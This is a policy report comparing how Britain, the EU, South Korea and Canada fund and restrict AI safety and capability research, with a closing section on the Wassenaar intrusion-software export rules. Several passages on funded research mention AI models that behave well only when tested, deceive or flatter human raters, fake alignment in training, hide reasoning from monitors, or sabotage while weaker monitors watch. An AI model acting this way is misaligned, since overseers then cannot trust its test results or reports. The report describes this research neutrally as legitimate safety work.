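British officials divide AI safety work among three separate efforts, whereas the Pentagon put nearly all of its AI research under the word "trusted". The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), pays for research on AI that might act against people's intentions. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk projects, wants mathematical proof that important systems are safe. DSIT also wants to expand the industry of companies that check other companies' AI.

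### A new name for the institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office.

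The government also stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. If so, the change ended little existing research. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. The government had promised to tackle these harms through its own institute, and Birtwistle saw no sign that anyone else would take them on.

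The risk of losing control of AI stayed in the AI Security Institute's remit. The institute's listed risk areas include systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, manipulation, and the effects of widespread use on society. "Security" therefore covers more in Britain than it did in the United States when the American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June. The British institute now wants work like using the sample interpretability tool to catch a model concealing errors, but a team testing whether a lending model is biased would have to look elsewhere for money.

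### The size and rules of the Alignment Project

Five months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute opened a fund for alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the fund started with £15 million and typically offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project. Universities, non-profits and companies from any country could apply. Non-profit applicants usually received grants, while companies could instead get venture capital in return for shares.

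The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of the total. By then new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, or about £450,000 per funded project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. The fund is large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

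The AI Security Institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two challenges, and a project is in scope if it aims to meet either one. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems try to. The second is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Scope therefore depends on a project's purpose. Reviewers then judge whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver.

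None of the fund's five criteria concerns capability gains, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a long list of answers to applicants' questions, does not mention them either. The fund therefore has no counterpart to the NSF clause that excluded safety gains that come from better general performance. However, each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria, so a charity worried about capability gains could mark a proposal down for them, and the applicant might never find out.

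### Alignment questions with commercial value

The research agenda shows why an exclusion would have been awkward. The AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* asks why some learning rates and batch sizes (settings that control how a model learns from its data) work better than others. It also asks what determines the exponents in scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as developers use more computation. The error is roughly proportional to C⁻ᵇ, where C is the amount of computation and b is the exponent.

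The exponent matters commercially. Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much computation, where b is the exponent. With a hypothetical exponent of 0.05, that is about a million times as much, and with 0.06, about 100,000 times. A researcher who found how to raise the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 would save developers roughly nine tenths of the computation.

The institute is asking because developers now mostly train a model first and find out afterwards how it behaves. A good theory of training might predict when a model will start to deceive people, so that developers could change course before spending the money or doing any harm. This is a sound reason, and it's hard to see how anyone could develop such a theory without learning something about performance too.

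One of the funded projects could advance both safety and capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. With present optimisers, nobody can predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. The new one should reach solutions with known probabilities, which might let developers steer training towards aligned ones. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design can "speed up convergence and improve performance". The project might have been allowed under NSF's clause, since its safety benefit is supposed to come from predictability. It would fail a strict effect test if the design change worked.

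Other awards are easier to classify as safety work. Researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen have two years of funding to study whether models detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass every safety check, and preventing this would not obviously make the model more capable.

The AI Security Institute sometimes asks for capability gains outright. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* invites work on making small, specialised models perform well at tasks such as coding. The idea is that developers can trust a weaker model more than a strong one, and can use it to monitor the strong one if it is good enough to spot sabotage. The agenda also suggests training such monitors to find security flaws in software, a skill equally useful to hackers. A reviewer who counted every capability gain against a project would therefore have to reject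 some of the monitoring work that the institute considers most urgent.

The AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* comes closest to judging research by its effect on general capabilities. The institute invites proposals for a benchmark of how well models judge research advice, and wants developers to show that scores are "uncorrelated from the broader progress" that comes from more computation and newer training methods. Ren and colleagues proposed much the same standard for all safety benchmarks. But the institute applies it only to this benchmark, and doesn't ask other applicants to show that their methods leave general performance unchanged.

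The fund's backers may help explain the omission. The private partners in NSF's programme were a charity and a foundation, whereas the Alignment Project's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which sell capable AI or the computing power to run it. These companies have little reason to object if alignment research also improves their products. There is no evidence that they shaped the criteria, and the government has a similar interest. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and presented alignment research as a way to overcome it.

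### Grants that leave the models alone

The institute's first grant scheme, launched in 2024 under its old name, the AI Safety Institute, avoids most of this difficulty by funding systemic safety. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) distinguishes this from model safety. Model safety means making the models themselves safer, while systemic safety means protecting the societies and infrastructure that use them. Researchers might study how a hospital can catch errors in AI-written referral letters, or how courts should deal with forged evidence. Catching more of those errors would make the hospital safer without any change to the model.

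*Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's official listing, describes the programme as looking "beyond the capabilities of the models themselves". The organisers assumed that models would become more capable and asked what everyone else should do in response.

The rules favour British organisations more than the Alignment Project's rules do. The lead applicant must work for an eligible British organisation, and at most 30% of a grant can go to partners abroad. Recipients keep their intellectual property but must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn and release any software under an open-source licence. The organisers expected so many applications that they reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random.

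*AI Safety Institute pledges £8.5 million for research projects* reported that about 20 projects would first receive up to £200,000 each. This would use at most about £4 million of the £8.5 million, and the organisers wanted to use the first results to decide what to fund in a second phase. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* confirms that 20 projects were selected. It also describes a separate Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers up to £200,000 per project for tools, evaluations and safeguards against misuse.

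### ARIA's proofs of safety

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. Safeguarded AI's researchers want to replace the usual evidence of safety, a record of tests that a system has passed, with a proof that covers every situation within a stated range.

The method consists of a world model, which describes the system's surroundings mathematically; a specification, which states what must or must not happen there; and a proof certificate, which is an argument that a computer can check. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, such certificates verify that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

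Suppose that an AI controller decides each hour how much water to let into a town's tank. The parts might look like this:

- **World model:** the new level is the old level plus the inflow minus the town's use, which is always between 1 and 2 metres of depth per hour.
- **Specification:** the level must stay between 2 and 10 metres.
- **Controller:** it lets in 2 metres when the level is below 6 metres, and 1 metre otherwise.

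If the level is between 2 and 6 metres, it stays the same or rises by up to 1 metre, so it ends between 2 and 7. If it is between 6 and 10, it stays the same or falls by up to 1, so it ends between 5 and 10. A tank that starts within the permitted range therefore never leaves it. These two steps are the certificate, which an engineer can check without knowing how the controller works or trusting whoever built it.

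The proof guarantees only what the specification states, and only if the model is accurate. If a pipe bursts and drains 5 metres an hour, the tank can run dry even though every line of the proof is correct. The specification also doesn't mention whether the water is clean. ARIA's researchers allow for some of this uncertainty by working with probabilities, but someone still has to decide what to put in the model. That may be the main obstacle for the sample camera project, because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian carrying a mattress looks like in fog.

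ARIA has changed the programme considerably since it began. Its earlier plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA compared the guarantees it hoped for to the ones people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One of the programme's three technical areas was machine learning, which included training autonomous systems that researchers could verify were safe.

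The second version of ARIA's programme thesis emphasises an open-source toolkit with which "fleets of AI agents" can quickly produce verified software and designs. ARIA has called this change a pivot, and explains on the programme's page that AI agents now write software far faster than human engineers, while people's ability to check its correctness has not kept up. Broadly, the earlier plan needed a special AI to guard the others, whereas the current one uses AI agents for the modelling and proving and relies on the checker to catch their mistakes.

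The same tools could lead to wider use of more capable AI. A water company that can't check an AI controller will probably keep its human operators, but a certificate would remove that reason for caution. ARIA treats wider deployment as a benefit if the AI comes with proof, and sees the danger in using AI without it. The programme's stated purpose is "enabling us to safely deploy AI" in fields where trust and correctness are essential, and ARIA expects verifying critical systems to make society much more resilient.

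That seems right for the tank, where the model is simple and the harm is easy to define. It is less convincing for a general assistant, because nobody can write a specification for every conversation. Developers could also use a proof checker, like the sample test suite, to train models, in this case to write better software and proofs. An open-source toolkit would be available to developers with no interest in safety. This may not matter much, since developers already have other proof checkers to train with.

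### Assurance as an industry

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, DSIT uses "AI assurance" to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Third-party providers do this for systems they neither built nor use. The techniques DSIT counts as assurance range from risk assessments and bias audits to formal verification, which includes ARIA's proofs. British companies can therefore still be paid to look for bias, even though the institute no longer focuses on it.

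A government market study from November 2024 counted 524 companies that supplied AI assurance in the United Kingdom, only 84 of which specialised in it. The 524 companies employed about 12,500 people and contributed roughly £1 billion to the economy. The study estimated that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government and industry removed certain obstacles, which implies growth of about 18% a year.

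The roadmap addresses several of these obstacles. Buyers can't easily tell a good assurance provider from a bad one, too few people have the right mix of skills, and developers often withhold information an assessor needs. DSIT's first step is to bring together professional bodies and other organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills. Certification or registration of individual assessors could follow. DSIT also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

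Assurance rarely improves a model's capabilities, because an assessor normally leaves the model unchanged. The risk is instead that the industry could reach its £6.5 billion growth target by selling certificates that nobody reads, without making any system safer. The target measures what customers pay, and customers may prefer an assessor who approves their product quickly. DSIT's attention to professional standards suggests that it is aware of this risk, but a voluntary code can do little about a provider that ignores it.

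### Who must report a sale

British restrictions on AI deals use none of these terms. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the government can block a takeover or attach conditions to it. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, any buyer, British or foreign, must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and again at certain higher levels. If a deal that requires notification goes ahead without approval, it is legally void, and the buyer can face fines or prison.

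Regulations made under the Act in 2021 define the AI sector in two steps. The first defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way designed to approximate human cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. Almost any modern AI system meets this definition.

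The second step narrows the sector sharply. The regulations cover a company only if it researches AI, or develops or produces something that uses AI, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. They do not exempt safety research or mention how capable a system is. The test is what the technology is used for, regardless of what the company hopes to achieve by it.

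The definition can therefore cover a safety company but not a company with a far more powerful model. A start-up that makes alarms for detecting AI-driven intrusions works on cyber security, so its buyer has to notify. The buyer of a company that builds a general writing assistant may not have to, at least under the AI heading. An assurance firm that reviews documents and interviews staff falls outside the definition because it does no AI research and produces no AI. If the same firm developed an AI face-recognition tool to test rival products, the definition would probably cover it.

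The government can also call in deals that nobody has to notify, including purchases of assets such as patents or software, if it suspects a risk to national security. The sale of a company outside the three uses may therefore still be reviewed.

The government consulted on revising the sector definitions, including the one for AI, between July and October 2025. The answers here follow the 2021 wording, so anyone planning a deal should check which version is in force.

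### The four sample projects under the grants and the Act

The last column assumes that a company carries out the project and that someone then wants to buy more than a quarter of it.

| Project | AI Security Institute grants | Mandatory notification under the Act (2021 wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision in rare conditions | Weak fit; the team would have to show relevance to alignment | Yes, as identifying objects and people |
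| Training on human preferences | Alignment Project, if the work deals with flawed or deceptive answers | No, unless the model is for one of the three uses |
| Interpretability tool | Alignment Project | Probably not, unless the company sells it for cyber security |
| Test suite for dangerous abilities | Challenge Fund | Probably, as research into AI for cyber security |

The camera team can apply to the Alignment Project, because the AI Security Institute told applicants that vision models were eligible if the work was relevant to AI safety. The institute's definition of alignment also includes reliable performance "in high-stakes environments", which surely covers a busy road in fog. But the project fits neither of the fund's two challenges well, because a camera that misses a pedestrian isn't attempting anything. The project's position under the Act is much clearer, since recognising pedestrians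 is exactly the sort of activity the regulations describe.

Research on preference training has a strong claim to a grant if it studies how the method fails. The institute worries that a model trained on people's judgements may learn to exploit their blind spots, and that a flawed scoring model could train it to deceive them. A team that only wanted to make an assistant more popular would have trouble showing relevance, but capability gains would not count against a project that aimed to make an assistant more honest.

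In *Interpretability*, a section of the agenda, the AI Security Institute asks for lie detectors that work on a model's internals. It also asks whether researchers can use those internals to bring out abilities that a model is hiding. Doing so would make tests for dangerous abilities more reliable and also give the developer fuller use of the model.

The Act could affect safety start-ups that take up the Alignment Project's offer of venture capital. An investor who buys 20% of the company behind the test suite doesn't have to notify anyone, but if a later round raises that stake to 30%, the company will probably have to wait for the government's approval before it gets the money.

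## How the European Union, South Korea and Canada list trustworthy AI

The European Union groups accuracy, robustness and safety under the word "trustworthy" in both its law and its research calls, whereas British officials fund alignment research and the assurance industry separately. South Korea lists "safe and trustworthy AI" as a technology to promote. Canada lists AI as a sensitive technology, and a project that aims to advance it can lose a federal grant if someone on the team has ties to certain foreign institutions.

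### Accuracy as a safety requirement

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which a group of experts presented in April 2019, call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines turn these aims into seven requirements, one of which is "technical robustness and safety". It has four parts: resistance to attack, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility. The guidelines thus include accuracy in the safety requirement, whereas NIST lists it under validity, a separate category from safety.

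The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI describe accuracy as especially important where a system directly affects people's lives. They also call for systems that can't avoid occasional errors to indicate how likely those errors are. This second property is calibration, and it barely correlated with accuracy when Ren and colleagues measured it directly. The accuracy entry therefore covers both a property that improves as models become more capable and one that mostly doesn't.

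The guidelines were voluntary, but the AI Act of 2024 made some of the same ideas binding. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". High-risk systems include many used to judge job applicants or borrowers. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, make the system resilient to errors and faults, and protect it from attacks such as tampering with its training data. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

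The preamble to the act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74*, links the "appropriate" level to the system's intended purpose, so it doesn't have to be as high as possible. A developer whose camera system fails in fog could therefore improve it or sell it for use in clear weather only. Another part of the preamble, on the same site, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. A camera system that stops the machine in fog is more robust in this sense, even if it recognises no more pedestrians than before. The law lists capability and safety together, but it doesn't require developers to make a system more capable in order to make it safer.

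Technical standards will partly determine how much accuracy is enough. A guide from the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA gives particular weight to a draft European standard, "AI Trustworthiness Framework — Part 2: Accuracy and Robustness", which also groups accuracy with robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. They also examine Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft or tampering.

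Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

Article 15 applies to products, and the act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Cars fall under separate vehicle law, and the Commission only has to take Article 15 into account when it writes new rules for cars. A university team working on any of the four sample projects may never have to comply with the article, but the same words appear in European funding calls.

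### What the Horizon Europe calls pay for

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research programme. Its calls list "expected outcomes", and applicants must show how their project would contribute to them. The table covers five calls, and its last column gives the number of outcomes that mainly involve systems doing more, or working faster or more cheaply.

| Call | Budget | Outcomes listed | Performance gains |
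|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and trustworthy generative AI for robotics and industrial automation (2025) | €85 million | 5 | 3, and 1 that mixes efficiency with easier certification |
| EU Frontier AI Initiative (2027) | €44 million | 3 | 2 |
| Next-generation AI agents (2026) | €38 million | 2 | 2, one of which includes robustness |
| Explainable and robust AI (2024) | €15 million | 2 | 1, which includes robustness |
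| Assessment of general-purpose AI (2025) | €7 million | 3 | None |

In the three largest calls, worth €167 million in total, seven of the ten outcomes are performance gains. Some of the classifications are debatable, but changing any one of them would not change the pattern.

The robotics call has both "robust" and "trustworthy" in its title, but none of its five outcomes is about preventing harm. Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on EU research funding, provides the full text in *Robust and trustworthy GenerativeAI for Robotics and industrial automation*. Applicants chose between robotics and manufacturing projects. For robotics, the Commission wanted foundation models that increase "autonomy and generalization capabilities", and a demonstration of those models in industry. For manufacturing, it wanted higher productivity, easier certification along with more reliable and efficient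 processes, and faster installation of production lines.

Safety does appear further down, in the description of the work. Projects "should address" protection against physical risks and digital threats, and the robotics projects are expected to improve accuracy and robustness "in line with the AI Act requirements". The wording of Article 15 has thus become a reason to fund better robots. This makes some sense, because a more accurate robot is less likely to misjudge the position of a person's arm and injure them. But every applicant also had to demonstrate an effect on industrial competitiveness, which would have been hard for a team that made a robot safer by making it slower.

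The 2027 call has "safe" in its title instead. According to Ideal-ist's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, the call opened on 17 November 2026 and closes on 18 March 2027, and the Commission expects to award the whole €44 million to one project. That project must contribute to stronger European capabilities in developing frontier models, lower computing costs, and safer advanced systems. Applicants must train a state-of-the-art model that can use tools, reason and solve problems on its own.

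The safety part is unusually specific for an official document. It suggests research on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims during training, models that exploit weaknesses in human oversight, and models that hide information in their written reasoning. It also includes jailbreaks, backdoors and interpretability. Safety researchers already work on nearly all of these topics, many of which have no obvious place under NIST's seven headings or in Article 15.

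However, a group that only wants to do this research can't win the grant without partners who build the model. The Commission requires a capability gain here, whereas the US National Science Foundation's 2023 programme ruled out projects whose safety benefit came mainly from better performance. The Commission also doesn't reserve any of the €44 million for safety. It did set amounts in the robotics call, where each project could spend up to €30 million on developing the foundation model and had to pass at least €10 million to other organisations for industrial applications.

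A reasonable argument for the combination is that researchers who study how models deceive people need capable models, which European universities mostly lack. If the work on efficiency succeeds, more universities will be able to afford such research. But that success would also weaken the AI Act's threshold. If a model needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain level of ability, a method that cuts this by two thirds brings it down to about 0.7 × 10²⁵, so the developer could build an equally capable model without triggering the presumption of systemic risk.

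The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) uses "robustness" in a different sense in its call on AI agents. One of the call's two outcomes is a significant improvement in the "autonomy, robustness and reliability" of agents through better planning, memory and reasoning. The other is teams of agents that can do more than any single agent. A briefing on the call in *Destination 3*, a Slovenian government document on gov.si, gives the goal as "[p]ushing the boundaries of current Agent AI technology". Monitoring gets a brief mention as part of good design. An agent that completes a ten-step task without losing track is both more robust in the Commission's sense and more capable.

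The same work programme lists six topics under a section heading that includes "trustworthy artificial intelligence services". They cover cloud networks, open-source internet software, data processing and access to data. The calls on frontier models and agents come under a different heading, "open strategic autonomy", which concerns Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Counting European spending on trustworthy AI by heading would therefore include work on the energy efficiency of data centres but leave out the research on deceptive models.

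### Two calls that treat safety differently

The 2024 call on explainable and robust AI is older and smaller, with a budget of €15 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Explainable and Robust AI*. It is the only one of the five calls in which the Commission accepts that safety may reduce performance. CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI* allows "an acceptable loss in accuracy and efficiency" in return for robustness and explainability. This doesn't exclude capability gains, but it lets teams propose methods that make a model slightly worse at its ordinary task. The Commission also wanted systems that can detect when conditions exceed what they can handle.

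Even so, the outcomes mix safety with capabilities. FASI's *Explainable and Robust AI* (2025) lists two: "[e]nhanced robustness, performance and reliability", and better explainability, accountability, transparency and autonomy. Projects needed to contribute to only one, so a team could choose the outcome that includes "performance" without making its model's decisions explainable.

The assessment call comes closest to pure safety research, though its title contains neither "safe" nor "trustworthy". Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* describes research into new ways to test general-purpose models, including for abilities that could help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The results should also help the EU's AI Office enforce the AI Act. The Commission expects benchmarks that systematically uncover hidden abilities, and it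 wants developers to have access to them. The benchmarks serve safety, though a developer could misuse them in the same way as the sample test suite.

Its budget of €7 million was about a twelfth of the robotics budget, even though each call drew 28 proposals. In each call, evaluators scored 20 proposals above the quality threshold, and the Commission funded two.

### The European list of critical technologies

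In October 2023 the European Commission published its *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* to find out where the EU might lose important technology to rivals. AI is the second area, after advanced semiconductors. According to the consultancy Zabala, the AI entry covers computer vision, object recognition, language processing, data analytics and the computing that AI runs on, from large data centres to small local devices. Safety, trustworthiness, robustness and interpretability are not among them.

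The absence is less surprising than it would be in a funding call, because officials drew up the list by asking what a hostile government might want to obtain, and probably had powerful abilities in mind. The entries are only a "likely focal point", so officials could still look at safety research if they thought a leak would matter. In the accompanying recommendation, the European Commission calls the list a "living document" and puts AI among four areas with the most sensitive and immediate risks.

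The list itself doesn't fund or restrict any technology. The Commission recommended that member states assess the risks together with it, and any restriction would need a separate decision. The list and the funding calls serve different purposes, so a computer vision team could find its field on a list of technologies at risk of leaking and, a month later, in a call that offers money to improve it.

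### South Korea's label and what it brings

South Korea's science ministry announced twelve national strategic technologies in October 2022, with fifty "focus technologies" under them. AI has four of these: efficient learning and AI infrastructure, advanced modelling and decision-making, industrial uses of AI, and 안전·신뢰 AI, usually translated as "safe and trustworthy AI". The Korean word 신뢰 means trust, and engineers use a closely related word for reliability, so the label has the same ambiguity as the English and European ones and could cover both a model that refuses dangerous requests and a model that rarely breaks down.

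South Korea's list nevertheless separates safety from capability more clearly than the EU's does. Safety has its own line, equal in rank to modelling and infrastructure, much as "AI assurance" did in the American list of 2024. But the line only names a property the AI should have and includes no test of a project's effects, so a safe and trustworthy AI project could also raise capability, and the government would presumably welcome that.

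A special act in force since September 2023 gives the strategic technologies a legal basis. It allows the ministry to change the list, so the 2022 wording may be out of date. Under the act, the government draws up five-year plans and favours the listed technologies in its research budget. In the August 2024 plan, it promised more than 30 trillion won over five years for all twelve areas, including batteries and space, so it is hard to tell from the total how much goes to AI safety.

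Tax credits depend on a different list with almost the same name, the tax law's "national strategic technologies". Parliament added AI to it only in February 2025. Small and medium-sized companies can claim tax credits worth 40% to 50% of their research costs on a qualifying technology, compared with a usual 25%. A start-up that spends 1 billion won on an interpretability tool would save at least 400 million won in tax if the tool qualified and about 250 million if it didn't.

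The finance ministry defines the qualifying technologies by decree, so a project that the science ministry counts as safe and trustworthy AI can still miss the higher tax credit if it doesn't match one of the decree's technical descriptions. A university lab has no taxable profit, so it gains little from the credit and benefits mainly from the research budget.

### Canada's list and the affiliation rule

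Canada's list looks similar but serves the opposite purpose. In January 2024 the government published the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, which has applied since that spring to new grants from the three federal research councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation. The policy consists of two lists, one of which covers eleven sensitive technology research areas, including AI, robotics and quantum science. The other names foreign universities and laboratories linked to military or state security bodies. It initially included just over a hundred, in China, Russia and Iran.

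Under the policy, applicants first say whether their project "aims to advance" a listed technology. If it does, nobody working on the grant may be affiliated with a named institution or receive money or other support from one. The councils can refuse a whole application over a single affiliation. The rule covers current ties, so a researcher who has given up a visiting post at a named university can still apply.

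The AI entry covers AI chips, computer vision, data science and big data, digital twins (computer models that mirror a real object or process), machine learning and natural language processing. It does not list safety, assurance or interpretability, and the policy does not exempt them. Nearly all safety research on modern AI is machine learning research, so most of it probably falls under the entry.

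The phrase "aims to advance" is open to interpretation. The government says it isn't meant to cover projects that merely use a technology already in wide use. A biologist who classifies frogs with a standard vision model, for example, isn't advancing computer vision. A safety team could try to make the same argument, that it studies existing models without improving them. Applicants apply this kind of purpose test to themselves, at least at first.

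Canada also funds safety research through an AI safety institute it opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. A researcher might therefore be encouraged by one part of the government and have to fill out a security form for another. For most researchers the form is a minor nuisance, since a team without ties to named institutions can still get a grant to work on any listed technology.

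The policy is harder on researchers who want to work with Chinese colleagues on safety. Bucknall and colleagues rated some kinds of joint work between rivals, such as developing procedures for reporting incidents, as low risk. Canada's list makes no such distinction within machine learning. An exemption for safety would fix this, but a vision team with a military partner abroad would then have a reason to present its work as accident prevention, and officials would need a way to tell the difference. A broad rule with no exemption is crude, but applicants can't avoid it by retitling their projects.

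### Listed in Seoul, unlisted in Ottawa

Suppose researchers in Seoul and Toronto work together on an interpretability tool, and one member of the Toronto group has a part-time post at a named university. The team will want its work to count as safe and trustworthy AI in South Korea, because this improves its chances of funding. It will also want to show the Canadian government that the work doesn't aim to advance machine learning, because otherwise that member has to give up the post or leave the project.

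A team can truthfully say both things only if making AI safer is separable from making it more capable, which is the standard Ren and colleagues proposed for all safety research. The interpretability team might be able to defend both statements, at least until someone uses its tool to speed up a model. The camera team couldn't, because its method just makes recognition better.

European grants both fund AI work and restrict who can take part. The Commission limits the frontier AI call to organisations from EU countries, Iceland, Norway and a short list of partners that includes Canada, South Korea and, as a recent addition, Japan. An organisation based in an eligible country but controlled from an ineligible one can take part only with an approved guarantee, and Ideal-ist notes that organisations under Chinese control are not allowed to offer one. The work programme also sets a condition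 on Chinese universities linked to China's industry ministry.

These European conditions depend on who owns or controls an organisation, while the Canadian policy depends on each researcher's affiliations. The Toronto member's part-time post could therefore lose the team its Canadian grant without breaching the European ownership rules. Neither the EU nor Canada considers whether the work would make AI more capable before applying these restrictions.

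### The four sample projects in Europe, South Korea and Canada

| Project | EU AI Act | Horizon Europe calls | EU critical list (2023) | South Korea (2022 wording) | Canada's sensitive list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision in rare conditions | Accuracy and robustness, if the product is high-risk | Robotics call, for industrial uses | Listed, as computer vision | Autonomous driving, or safe and trustworthy AI | Listed, as computer vision |
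| Training on human preferences | Article 55, as a way to reduce risks from a large model | Frontier AI call | Listed, as language processing | Safe and trustworthy AI, or advanced modelling | Listed, as machine learning |
| Interpretability tool | Helps developers meet transparency duties | Frontier AI or assessment call | Not named | Safe and trustworthy AI | Probably listed, as machine learning |
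| Test suite for dangerous abilities | Article 55, as model evaluation | Assessment call | Not named under AI | Safe and trustworthy AI | Unclear; possibly cyber security |

The camera team has the most choice in Europe and South Korea. If its work is for cars, it fits most naturally in the Korean list under advanced mobility, which includes autonomous driving as a focus technology. The team would lose nothing by choosing that area, because both areas are strategic. In Canada, the team has no good argument that its work is off the list, because a method that recognises more pedestrians in fog clearly advances computer vision.

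A project on preference training fits the European frontier call well if it studies how a model learns to please its human raters without doing what they want. In Canada, the team would have to claim that a new training method doesn't advance machine learning, and few reviewers would accept that claim.

The test suite is the hardest to classify under Canada's list. It trains no model, so it arguably advances measurement rather than AI. But its tasks about breaking into a power company's network come close to cyber security technology, which the list includes under digital infrastructure. The suite might therefore fall outside the AI entry but under another entry with the same rule on affiliations.

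## When export rules caught defensive security research

Canada's sensitive list has no exemption for safety research. In computer security, however, governments have tried an exemption based on purpose, after an export control aimed at spyware turned out to cover defensive research too.

### Why the definition covered defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member then controls under its own law. In December 2013 the members added items related to "intrusion software". *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the target as surveillance tools popularly called "state trojans" or spyware.

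The definition, reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), has two conditions. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. It must also extract data, change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside.

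Neither condition depends on who uses the software or whether the device's owner agrees. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a short program called an exploit to prove that the flaw is real. The exploit gets past the phone's protections and makes it run the researcher's instructions, which is also how spyware gets in. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which help people find flaws, but it has no exception for exploits written to prove that a flaw matters.

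The members listed the tools for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop it, but not the software itself. Otherwise, anyone who carried an infected phone across a border would have been exporting spyware. The entries still affected defenders, because much of what they exchange is knowledge of how an attack works. BIS confirmed that the entries covered products for penetration testing, in which a company has its own network attacked to find weak points. The technology entry included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices".

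### The American proposal of May 2015

The European Union adopted the 2013 changes in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015), which described the definition as overbroad. On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed a rule that would require a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost none of the usual licence exceptions. Applicants would have to describe their product's functions in detail and give BIS the relevant source code if it asked.

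BIS planned to look favourably on exports to some recipients, including most foreign subsidiaries of American companies and the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. But it would normally refuse a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit a flaw that has no fix yet. Manufacturers need to hear about these flaws most urgently. An American researcher with unpublished details of one in a German company's software could have needed a licence to explain it to that company, and BIS would normally have refused.

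BIS seems to have suspected a problem. It asked the public whether the rule would harm "legitimate vulnerability research" and admitted it didn't know the rule's impact. It expected broad licences for certain recipients to make up for some of the lost exceptions.

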